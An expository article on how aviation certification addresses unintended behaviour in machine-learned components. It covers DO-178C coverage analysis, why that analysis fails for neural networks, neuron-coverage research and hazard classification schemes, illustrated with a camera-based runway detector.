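# Unintended behaviour in machine-learned aviation systems, and whether a development process can show that every source has been addressed

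## How aircraft systems are approved and what counts as unintended behaviour

An aviation authority must approve an aircraft's design before the aircraft may carry passengers. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in the European Union. This approval, called certification, applies to a complete aircraft or engine. Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that the authorities do not certify software separately, because its safety depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses it.

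Manufacturers have decades of practice in assembling evidence about software that engineers write line by line. In machine learning, an algorithm instead derives the program's behaviour from a large set of examples supplied by developers. An authority expects the evidence to show, among other things, that a system does only what its designers intended. This is hard to show for a learned system, and even the word "unintended" needs careful definition.

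### Two demands on every system

The central rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, which has a close European counterpart. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply with the US rule.

The applicant for approval, usually the manufacturer, must show that each system works properly once installed, throughout the operating envelope in the flight manual and in the conditions the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence, lightning, vibration and an uneven power supply. The applicant must also show that failures with bad consequences are rare, and that the worse the consequences, the rarer the failure. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises the European text as requiring that a system safely perform its intended function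 under all foreseeable conditions. The intended function is what the specification requires the system to do under stated operating conditions.

The FAA distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, such as a wire breaking or a chip burning out. An error is a mistake a person makes in specifying, designing, building, flying or maintaining the aircraft. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. The rule limits "failure conditions", which are effects on the aircraft and the people in or near it, caused by failures, errors or both.

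Engineers identify these conditions through a functional hazard assessment. Early in the design, they ask how each aircraft function could be lost or go wrong, and judge how bad the result would be. They rely on service experience and judgement, and mostly set aside how the function will be implemented. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind. Its software may be very complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Describing failures this way keeps the assessment short, and it lets engineers list "misleading information" without knowing what inside the system might produce it.

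The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each. Each class also corresponds to an assurance level, identified by a letter, that determines how rigorously engineers must develop the items involved.

| Class | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
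| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 10⁻³ (for reference; no calculation required) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates. The FAA recounts that in the 1960s the British authority, working on Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Analysing every hazard to check the total looked impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions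 and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. Rushby reports another way to derive the figure. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If ten systems each have ten catastrophic failure conditions, and none of these should occur in that time, the allowable rate for each condition is about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The FAA applies the figure only to contributors that engineers can treat statistically, and meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also does not allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is.

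### Why an assurance level is not a failure rate

Engineers can take failure rates for parts such as pumps and relays from service records and combine them into a probability of failure for the whole system. Software, which does not wear out, misbehaves when an input exposes an error that somebody has made. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* states that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such errors.

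Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but not a complex one, either because nobody can determine all its states or because it would need too many tests. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts development assurance in place of exhaustive testing. Development assurance is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the worst outcome determines how much of this work the applicant must do.

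The usual guide for software is DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA recognises. Rapita Systems, a supplier of software verification tools, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. Independence, which means that someone outside the development team does the checking, is required for 33 objectives at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C. The maximum allowed probability of failure is a hundred times lower at level A than at level B, but level A has only two more objectives.

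Rapita's table lists probability ceilings beside the software levels. Each ceiling applies to a failure condition, while the level determines the work developers must do. A reader could easily conclude from the table that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, but nobody has measured that. Rushby calls the relation between the levels and the ceilings a conundrum, because the objectives all concern correctness and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure.

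Rushby's preferred answer comes from earlier work by Bertolino and Strigini and by Littlewood. In this work, software is perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Assurance work cannot establish perfection, but it can raise the probability that a reasonable person assigns to it. Perfect software does not fail, so the probability of failure is the probability that the software is imperfect multiplied by the probability that imperfect software fails. More assurance lowers the first factor. The result is a degree of belief rather than an observed frequency. It depends on the difference between correct and perfect software, which matters a good deal for learned systems. Software is correct if it meets its written requirements, but to be perfect it must meet the requirements that people should have written.

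### A detector that learns what a runway looks like

A camera-based runway detector assists a pilot on approach. It receives a forward-facing image and reports whether a runway is in view and where its corners lie. Vidot and colleagues use runway detection to show why engineers turn to machine learning, because no text or conventional model can capture every way a runway may look across all weather, light and sensor conditions. Developers collect images instead, perhaps millions of them.

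In supervised learning, each image comes with a label giving the right answer, which here would be the true position of the runway. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as using pairs of inputs and answers (xᵢ, uᵢ) to find a function h_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, that comes as close as possible to the true relation between them. For a detector, the function is usually a neural network, which passes the image through layers of simple arithmetic units. Most of the parameters are weights, the numbers on the links between units. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of the mismatch between the network's outputs and the labels. No engineer chooses the weights individually, and they do not usually correspond to anything physical.

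Developers divide their images into three separate sets. They use the training set to determine the weights, the validation set to compare versions and choose settings that training leaves open, such as the number of layers, and the test set to judge the result. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes that a separate quality or certification team hold the test set so that the developers never see it, because a network can fit the peculiarities of its training images and do badly on others. The important property in service is generalisation, the model's performance on inputs from its domain that it did not train on. Developers cannot collect every future input, so they use the test images as a sample. This works only if the test images are independent of the training images and come from the same distribution.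 A related property, robustness, is how far the outputs stay acceptable when something disturbs the input, such as dirt on the lens.

Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* that the usual performance measures give the average error over a set of data. In machine learning, "error" means a difference between the model's output and the right answer. It need not involve an error in the FAA's sense, which is a mistake somebody made.

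After training and testing, the developers freeze the weights, so the model does not learn in service and always produces the same output for a given image. To improve it later, the manufacturer trains a new model to replace it. Ordinary code prepares the camera image for the model and converts its numerical output into something a display can use. Engineers assure the model and this code as one unit, the learned component ("machine learning constituent" in the draft aviation standard).

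Engineers also have to state the range of conditions for which they design the component, called the operational design domain. For the detector, this might be paved runways in daylight, above a minimum visibility and within certain distances and approach angles. Durand and colleagues would also have the applicant estimate how often each condition will occur, because the three sets of images should reflect those proportions.

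The detector goes through the functional hazard assessment like any other equipment. In an illustrative assessment for vision-based landing, Durand and colleagues class "runway not detected" as major, with assurance level C and a permitted probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. This is looser than the FAA's ceiling of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. For a failure that matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA divides the probability per flight by one hour, so with one approach per flight the example's limit is equivalent to 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. A full assessment would also need entries for a runway reported in the wrong place or where none exists. These failures could well be worse. Rushby counts malfunction and unintended function as kinds of failure alongside loss of function, and notes that both are often more serious than loss.

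### The definition and its edges

Unintended behaviour is anything a system does that its validated requirements do not call for, whether or not it is dangerous. Requirements are validated when engineers have checked that they are complete and correct, before asking whether the system meets them. In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* (2022), Cofer says that showing the absence of unintended behaviour is one of the important certification objectives for airborne software. In conventional software, Cofer notes, such behaviour is associated with an identifiable feature, such as particular lines of code. This is one reason engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that requirements-based tests exercise. In a learned model, unintended behaviour may emerge from the training data and not be traceable to any line of code.

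The definition concerns the design, so it excludes random hardware failure. A burnt-out image sensor can also make the detector misbehave, but only in the one aircraft where that part no longer matches the design. Engineers can estimate how often such failures happen, and a second sensor offers some protection. An unintended behaviour in a frozen model is present in every aircraft in the fleet from delivery. A second copy of the model gives no protection, because it has the same weights and returns the same wrong answer to the same image.

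Poor performance is a failure to meet a requirement. If the requirement allows a detector to miss one runway in ten thousand approaches and it misses one in a thousand, a large enough test will reveal the shortfall. Unintended behaviour is something the model does that no requirement mentions, so testers working from the requirements have no reason to look for it.

Errors within a known error rate are harder to classify. Under the same allowance of one miss in ten thousand approaches, a detector might miss a runway on a hazy afternoon, as one of a few scattered misses within the permitted rate. This is not unintended behaviour, because engineers accepted such misses when they set the rate and designed the rest of the system around it. But the detector might instead miss one airport's unusually pale runway every time. If that airport receives one in every twenty thousand approaches, the average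 miss rate may still be within the allowance, but a pilot landing there faces a certain miss. This pattern is unintended because no requirement calls for a detector that misses pale runways, even though each miss, counted singly, fits the permitted rate. An average over the whole test set does not distinguish between the two cases.

The detector might also accurately outline a runway that the airport has closed for resurfacing. If its requirement is to report runways in view, this behaviour is intended. It may still create a hazard, a system state that can lead to harm, if the pilot takes the outline to mean that the runway is fit to land on. In Rushby's terms, the detector is correct but not perfect. However, if the validated requirements for the whole landing system limit it to usable runways, the landing system has behaved in an unintended way, even though the detector meets its own specification.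 Any claim about unintended behaviour therefore has to name the level of requirements it refers to. For a learned component, even that may not be enough to decide whether a behaviour is intended, because the training images carry part of the specification that nobody managed to put into words.

Finally, suppose that the detector runs while the aircraft taxis and reports a runway whenever the camera faces a hangar with a striped door. The display stays blank until the approach begins, so no pilot sees the report and it has no effect. This is still unintended behaviour, because no requirement calls for it. It is harmless only because the display is blank, and the display is separate from the model. Similar stripes on a warehouse roof under the approach path could trigger the same false report while the display is on.

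## How conventional software is shown to contain nothing unintended, and why the method fails for learned models

Testers who work from requirements have no reason to look for behaviour that no requirement mentions. This was already a problem for hand-written code, and DO-178C deals with it by requiring engineers to account for every piece of the program, whether or not anyone suspects it of causing unintended behaviour.

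### From requirements to code and back

Ordinary code turns the runway detector's output into an outline on the pilot's display. Engineers begin with high-level requirements for this code, such as drawing the outline only when the detector's confidence exceeds a set value. They refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. Some requirements, such as a rule for what to draw when a runway corner lies off the screen, come from design choices and correspond to nothing at the level above. DO-178C calls these derived requirements. Engineers must report them to the people who carry out the safety assessment, because they add behaviour that nobody requested.

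The next step is traceability. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states the principle that engineers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Reviewers find unimplemented requirements by tracing from the requirements to the code, and find code that nobody asked for by tracing in the other direction.

Testers then write tests from the requirements and not from the code, because tests written from the code would tend to confirm whatever it does, including things it should not do. The tests cover normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as a corner with an impossible coordinate.

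Passing these tests is evidence that the software does what it should, but not that it does nothing else. Engineers therefore also record which parts of the program ran during the tests (structural coverage analysis). At level C, every statement must run at least once. At level B, every decision, such as an "if", must also come out both true and false. At level A, engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself (modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC). Level D has no structural coverage objective.

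### What it means when a line has not run

Suppose that all the tests pass but some lines have not run. NASA's software engineering handbook lists four possible explanations, and Rapita Systems gives the same four with the action that each calls for. In the display code, they might look like this:

| Finding | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | Code that blanks the outline when the camera reports a fault; a requirement exists, but nobody wrote a test for it | Write the test |
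| Missing requirement | Code that trims the outline at the edge of the screen; the display needs it, but no requirement mentions it | Write the requirement and its tests |
| Dead code | Code that draws a fixed outline, left over from a sales demonstration | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | Code for a second camera that only another aircraft type carries | Show that it cannot run by accident |

Some cases are borderline. *MC/DC coverage assumptions*, a discussion among system safety engineers, mentions defensive code, such as a default branch that a coding standard requires even though the other branches already handle every possible input. Engineers can sometimes leave such code in place and document why no test reaches it.

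The leftover demonstration code could draw a runway where none exists, which is clearly unintended behaviour. Engineers can find this code without guessing what it does, because its lines did not run and they do not correspond to any requirement.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) quotes two official texts on the purpose of this work. According to DO-178C, verification shows that the software satisfies its requirements and "provides confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". DO-248C, a companion volume that answers common questions about the standard, describes structural coverage analysis as a way to "support demonstration of absence of unintended functions", but neither text promises proof of that absence.

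### Cofer's argument

Darren Cofer is an engineer at the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace and served on the committee that developed DO-178C. In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, he distinguishes unintended behaviour that belongs to identifiable code from unintended behaviour that emerges from training data. The conventional method assumes the first kind, where engineers who account for every piece of a program will find the one responsible. In a neural network, an input unlike any in training can activate the units in a new combination and produce an unexpected output, even though every unit has run many times before, so engineers can account for every piece and still miss the behaviour.

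The code in a learned component passes the usual checks easily. It goes through the network layer by layer, multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. Engineers can trace every line to a requirement to run the network. But the same lines would also run a network trained to recognise cats, because everything specific to runways is in the weights. Course slides from NIST, the US standards institute, note that the algorithm and code stay the same, while the weights vary and the behaviour depends on the training inputs. AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020), from an aerospace industry research body, notes that engineers can list a network's weights and connections, but the list does not describe the intended behaviour. They may therefore have no way to trace the network back to its requirements.

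Structural coverage is just as easy to achieve and just as uninformative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every unit takes part in the calculation for every input, so a single test can give 100% coverage. For example, one photograph of a runway could be enough.

### Three units that pass every test

A network with one input and three units is enough to show the problem. Suppose the intended output is 0 for every x from 0 to 10, and training has produced this function:

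f(x) = ReLU(x − 4) − 2 ReLU(x − 5) + ReLU(x − 6)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a function common in neural networks. It returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is "off" when it returns 0 and "on" when it returns a positive number. Testers try every whole number from 0 to 10 except 5.

| x | ReLU(x − 4) | ReLU(x − 5) | ReLU(x − 6) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
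| 5 (not tested) | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

All ten tests pass, the tests run all the code, and each unit is off in some tests and on in others. But between the tested points 4 and 6, the output rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 5 and falls back to 0.

A programmer could create a similar fault by writing "if x equals 5, return 1; otherwise return 0". The program would pass the same ten tests, but "return 1" would never run during them, and coverage analysis would show engineers the unexecuted code. The network has no such line, and it has no faulty unit to delete, because the same three units added together produce both the wrong output at 5 and the right outputs from 6 onwards. At x = 10, the output would be −6 instead of 0 without the first unit, 10 without the second, and −4 without the third.

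Pruning a network uses a different criterion from removing dead code, although AVSI compares the two. Engineers remove dead code because no requirement calls for it. They prune the weights and units that contribute least to a network's output, whether or not anyone wants that contribution. Pruning often removes more than 90% of a network with little loss of performance. But every unit in the three-unit network has a large effect, so pruning would leave the fault in place.

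The testers could have tried x = 5, or even all eleven whole numbers. When there are too many inputs to test them all, testers divide them into groups that the requirements treat alike and try a few from each. If a conventional program treats some members of a group differently, the extra branch usually shows up as code that has not run. This network changes its behaviour at 4, 5 and 6, but the requirement does not mention these changes and the coverage results do not show them.

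Testing every possible input is infeasible for images. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network that reads airport signs from colour images of only 128 by 128 pixels. With 256 levels for each colour value, the number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits.

### What became of neuron coverage

Researchers have looked for an equivalent of structural coverage for networks. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the first such measure, neuron coverage, which is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Covering a unit therefore takes more than running its arithmetic. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7% of the units in one network and 83.6% in another.

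Several refinements followed. For k-multisection neuron coverage, testers divide the range of each unit's output on the training data into k sections and count how many the tests reach. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a family of measures modelled on MC/DC. One of them, sign-sign coverage, is based on whether a change of sign in one unit can independently change the sign of a unit in the next layer.

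In the three-unit network, the ten tests give 100% neuron coverage with a threshold of 0. If testers divide each unit's range over the inputs from 0 to 10 into three sections, the tests also reach every section. If they divide it into seven, the tests miss four of the 21 sections. One of these corresponds to inputs around 5 and would lead testers to the fault. The other three correspond to inputs between 7 and 9, where the output is correct. The finer measure helps here because each unit depends on a single number, so dividing the unit's range also divides the inputs. But a unit in a runway detector may depend on thousands of pixels, and very different images can give it the same value.

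Testers could instead record which combinations of units are on together. The test at x = 6 passes with the first two units on and the third off, but the same combination gives an output of 0.9 at x = 5.1. The number of possible combinations also doubles with every added unit.

Experiments on full-sized networks have been discouraging. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 empirical studies. In one of the earliest, Li and colleagues found that high-coverage tests exposed errors mainly because the test generators produced adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to cause mistakes. On natural inputs, they found no significant correlation between coverage based on unit outputs and the misclassification rate. Other studies found that coverage was only weakly related to robustness, and that adding inputs that raised coverage did not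 necessarily make models more robust.

Some measures have done better, such as surprise coverage, which is based on how far a test input's unit outputs differ from those of the training data. In a 2024 comparison of test sets of equal size, surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial examples, while measures based on unit outputs alone did not. This evidence has limited value for the runway detector, whose likely problems are unusual runways and weather rather than adversarial examples. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that research on coverage has concentrated on adversarial examples and has hardly evaluated other inputs that cause wrong predictions.

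Kim and colleagues also examined Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure that its designers presented as an improvement on earlier ones. It measures how widely the units' outputs spread and how they vary together. Extra tests can lower the score. For example, if two tests give a unit the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two tests that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. To prevent this, the designers ignored any test that did not raise the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

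Even a coverage measure that predicted errors well would not let engineers explain gaps in coverage as they can with code. Suppose one unit in the runway detector stays below the activation threshold in every test. If it were a line of code that no test had run, engineers would look for the requirement behind it and decide which of the four explanations applied. The unit has no requirement of its own, so they cannot tell whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the unit is superfluous. They could generate images that activate it, but in experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, raising neuron coverage tended to produce less natural inputs and was sometimes accompanied by worse fault detection.

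Work on replacements continues. The University of Stuttgart's *CoVernet* project, which began in 2025, is developing a measure of how thoroughly tests explore a network's decisions. The project is based on the view that neuron coverage does not show whether testers have covered the operational design domain.

### Did coverage ever prove absence?

A defender of learned models can rightly object that coverage never proved the absence of unintended behaviour in ordinary software either. If a programmer typed the three-unit formula by hand, the ten tests would again give full coverage and miss the fault. A research report for the FAA on object-oriented software describes coverage analysis as a measure of how complete the requirements-based tests are, which "supports" showing that unintended behaviour is absent. It would therefore be unfair to demand proof of absence from learned models when nobody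 demanded it from other software.

Coverage analysis still helped, because it replaced the open-ended question of what else the software contained with a finite list of unexplained items for engineers to work through. It was good at exposing extra branches, forgotten features and special cases, which tests based on requirements easily miss. Engineers relied on traceability and review to find wrong arithmetic in lines that had already run, which coverage analysis was poor at exposing. A hand-written version of the formula would need a low-level requirement to justify the constants 4, 5 and 6, and a reviewer would very likely ask why a function that should always return 0 contains them.

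Engineers lose both checks with a learned model, because its constants come from training, may number in the millions, and have no requirement that a reviewer can compare them with. The objection is therefore a good argument that ordinary software is not proven free of unintended behaviour, but it does not show that learned models can be checked equally well. Confidence in a learned model has to come from other evidence, such as mathematical proof about the finished model, or from monitors that limit its effect in flight.

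### The committee's statement and the assurance levels

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, reached a similar view. Their joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation issued a statement of concerns in April 2021 (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). The SAE edition, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, reviews the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems, assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine-learning development, and outlines what a new standard would need.

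Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise three concerns. The existing standards do not provide for specifications in the form of data. Gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviours. Because a model's behaviour comes from data, engineers find it harder to predict and detect unexpected behaviours with conventional validation and verification. The committee concluded that traditional development assurance was not sufficient on its own, but did not recommend abandoning it. The ordinary code around a model still has to go through DO-178C.

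How much the gap matters depends on the assurance level. Dmitriev and colleagues worked through the level D objectives for a hypothetical version of their sign reader that announces signs to a taxiing pilot. They treated the training images as part of the high-level requirements and had reviewers check them. They also sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they tested, so reviewers could trace each image to a requirement. They concluded that a network could meet all the necessary objectives at this level. However, their tracing covers only the images, not the network's weights.

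Dmitriev and colleagues list structural coverage and the verification of low-level requirements as unsolved problems from level C upwards. They suggest, among other things, using dissimilar redundant components, so that a level C function could use components developed to level D. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that researchers have since shown learned models to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for selected applications, including sign reading, but that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level. In their illustrative assessment, Durand and colleagues classed failure to detect a runway as level C, the lowest level at which DO-178C requires engineers to account for code that the tests have not run.

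## Classes of unintended behaviour that matter for safety

Engineers have no list of unexplained code to work through in a learned model, so they need another way to organise the search for unintended behaviour and choose remedies. Some behaviours, such as a false runway report on a blank display, are harmless and need no remedy.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) use a property called innocuity to separate harmless behaviours from harmful ones. A product has this property if the parts not required for its intended behaviour have no unacceptable impact. The FAA and NASA are considering innocuity and two other properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards cannot handle.

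Engineers can divide the behaviours that remain by how an output leads to a hazard, by where in development the behaviour arose, or by whether the developers knew about the situation that triggers it. Security specialists also ask whether somebody caused the failure on purpose. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) separate failures caused by an attacker from those that arise without one. A runway detector that misses a runway when nobody has attacked it belongs to the second group. Microsoft used the taxonomy to change its software development process across the company.

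### How an output contributes to a hazard

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, start from the component's output and its effect on the wider system. A hazard contribution mode is a way the output can bring that system into a hazardous state. Engineers would use these modes alongside failure modes and effects analysis, an established method of listing the ways each component can fail and tracing the effects upwards through the system. The modes also cover hazardous outputs that do not involve a component failure.

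The modes combine two distinctions. Performance is expected if the component does at least as well in service as it did in validation, on inputs that the requirements cover. It is unexpected if something emerges in service that the developers neither anticipated nor saw in validation. An output is accurate if it matches or nearly matches a reference value, and "with error" otherwise. In supervised learning, the reference is the correct label. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the reference is the action that earns the most reward.

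| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A car measures its distance correctly, but from an old lane marking | A car judges the edge of its lane to be farther away than it is |
| **Unexpected** | An aircraft avoids a collision by turning left where the rules require a right turn | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothing |

An output can be expected without being intended, because developers may have seen similar outputs in validation although no requirement calls for them. Smith and colleagues blur this distinction. They define expected performance as the required output, but then include outputs under it that break the requirement. Their scheme is easier to apply if "expected" means only "in line with what validation showed".

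### Accuracy bounds, requirement limit and safety threshold

Smith and colleagues set three kinds of limit on a component's outputs. An output counts as accurate if it falls within the accuracy bounds, which depend on how much error the developers tolerate. An output outside these bounds may still be operationally acceptable, up to the limit in the requirement. Beyond that limit, the component has failed. The safety threshold is a separate limit that engineers derive from the safety limits of the whole system, and an output that crosses it can create a hazard.

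Suppose the runway detector reports the position of the runway's near end. Its accuracy bounds are 10 metres either way, and its requirement allows 30 metres. If the detector places the near end too close to the aircraft, the aircraft may touch down short of the pavement. According to the safety analysis, the landing system can tolerate only 5 metres of error in this direction. An error in the other direction does no harm because the runway is long.

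| Reported near end | Accuracy | Requirement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m too close | Accurate | Met | Safe |
| 8 m too close | Accurate | Met | Hazardous |
| 20 m too close | With error | Met | Hazardous |
| 40 m too close | With error | Failed | Hazardous |
| 20 m too far | With error | Met | Safe |
| 40 m too far | With error | Failed | Safe |

The 8-metre error meets every written requirement for the detector but is still hazardous. The requirement is at fault because it permits an error that the safety analysis rules out. Engineers could find this conflict before training began by comparing the requirement with the safety analysis. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a simple range of acceptable error may not be enough, especially for classification, where the limits may be complicated boundaries between inputs.

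### When the reference itself is wrong

An output can also be accurate and still hazardous. In the lane-marking example, a learned component finds the lane markings in a camera image and estimates the car's distance from them. The developers did not allow for temporary or removed markings in the training data. When roadworks change the lanes but leave the old markings visible, the component correctly locates an old marking and reports an accurate distance, which leads the car to steer into the neighbouring lane. Tighter accuracy bounds would not help, because the component is measuring from the wrong line.

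In the expected mode with error, the same function can cause the same accident on a road with normal markings. Camera position, image preparation and the combination of several sensors can all introduce errors. If the developers never compare these errors with the safety threshold, the component may overestimate the distance to the lane boundary, and a correction meant to keep the car in its lane may steer it out.

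In the collision-avoidance example, an unmanned aircraft has a component trained by reinforcement learning. Banking left is a legitimate way to avoid some collisions, so the component can learn it as the action with the highest reward. If another aircraft suddenly appears head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right, which moves them apart. If the component banks left while the other pilot obeys the rule, both aircraft move to the same side and may collide.

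Smith and colleagues class the left turn as unexpected and accurate. They suggest that the training data may have been unbalanced and that validation may have left out some collision geometries. Whether the turn counts as accurate depends on the reward the developers chose. If they had penalised breaches of the right-turn rule heavily enough, the same turn would have earned a low reward and counted as an error.

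Cofer (2023) describes a related problem in a real Boeing collision-avoidance network, found using Marabou, a tool that checks mathematically whether a network has a stated property. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction and were less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as intended, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This behaviour was unintended, but engineers could not say whether it was accurate in Smith and colleagues' sense without knowing which action earned the most reward.

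Their remaining example, the missed pedestrian, is an unexpected error. A detector performs well on average in training and validation but misses a person in dark clothing against an equally dark background in poor visibility, so the car does not brake. The developers did not see the problem in the averages because this combination of conditions is rare.

### Where the behaviour arose

Developers who want to correct a behaviour also need to know which part of their work produced it. The University of York's guidance on autonomous systems makes this an explicit task. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1.6 Identifying machine learning deviations* sets the objective of identifying potential sources of deviation from required behaviour in the learned parts of a system. According to the page, this is still necessary after developers have made every effort to meet the safety requirements, and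 it is often harder than in traditional systems because learned models are difficult to explain. A companion page, *3.2.1 Managing failures of machine learned elements*, adds that developers must show they have managed each mechanism they identify, which may take new requirements or a change to the system design. On both pages, the entry for practical guidance reads "To be determined".

The York guidance therefore sets the task but does not list the sources. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) is more structured and sets out properties that developers should demonstrate at each stage of the life cycle. For example, training data should be relevant, balanced, complete and accurate. Vidot and colleagues name bias, mislabelled data and an inadequate learning process as origins of unintended behaviour. A full classification by origin would cover specification,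 data, training, implementation and operation.

A manager can use a classification by origin to identify which team has to act, but not to judge how dangerous a behaviour is. One wrongly labelled image might have no effect on the finished detector, or it might contribute to a missed runway. Smith and colleagues intended their modes to fill this gap in the life-cycle framework by linking each stage's properties to hazards.

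### What the developers knew

The car industry's standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), addresses hazards that occur when nothing has broken. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance. An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. For instance, a detector that cannot recognise pale concrete has a performance insufficiency, and an approach to a pale runway is the triggering condition. ISO notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard does not cover cyberattacks, but Smith and colleagues include deliberately altered inputs among the causes of hazardous error.

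ISO's two kinds of insufficiency roughly match the distinction between accurate and erroneous outputs. A gap in the specification can produce an accurate but hazardous output, while a performance limit produces an error.

The standard is better known for dividing driving scenarios into four areas. Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains that engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. The priority is to discover potentially hazardous scenarios, which moves them from unknown to known. A discovered scenario remains unsafe until engineers improve the function or restrict its use. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the standard requires evidence that the driving function behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting further unknown and unsafe ones is sufficiently low.

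"Known" and "expected" overlap, but developers can know about a scenario without knowing what the model will do in it. For example, they may have listed fog as a scenario and tested the detector on a hundred foggy images, but it can still do something unexpected on the next one.

Developers can identify almost all of a network's unintended behaviour in the unusual case where the specification is a table they can check in full. Christensen and colleagues worked with simplified collision-avoidance systems that choose their advice from a very large table. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less memory. The developers could run the network on every entry and store the right answers to those it got wrong in a small lookup table. Their preferred networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries.

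This guarantees that the system matches the table at every point on the table's grid, but not between the points. It also corrects only departures from the table, so the corrected system will reproduce any hazardous advice the original table contains. Developers of a runway detector cannot use the method, because they have no table that gives the right answer for every possible image.

### Five behaviours of the runway detector

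The table below classifies five hypothetical behaviours under each scheme. In these examples, safety analysts listed runway closures as a danger, but nobody included closed runways in the training data. Tests revealed the low-sun error, which is within the 30-metre requirement. Nobody thought about parallel runways, pale concrete or striped hangar doors.

| Behaviour | Hazard contribution mode | Origin | Knowledge and safety |
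|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly outlines a runway that is closed for resurfacing | Expected and accurate | Specification | Known, unsafe |
| Places the near end 20 m too close in low sun | Expected with error | Data or training | Known, unsafe |
| Switches between two parallel runways, outlining each correctly | Unexpected and accurate | Specification or data | Unknown, unsafe |
| Always misses one airport's pale runway | Unexpected with error | Data | Unknown, unsafe |
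| Reports a runway at a striped hangar door while taxiing, with the display blank | None, because it is not hazardous | Operation | Unknown, safe |

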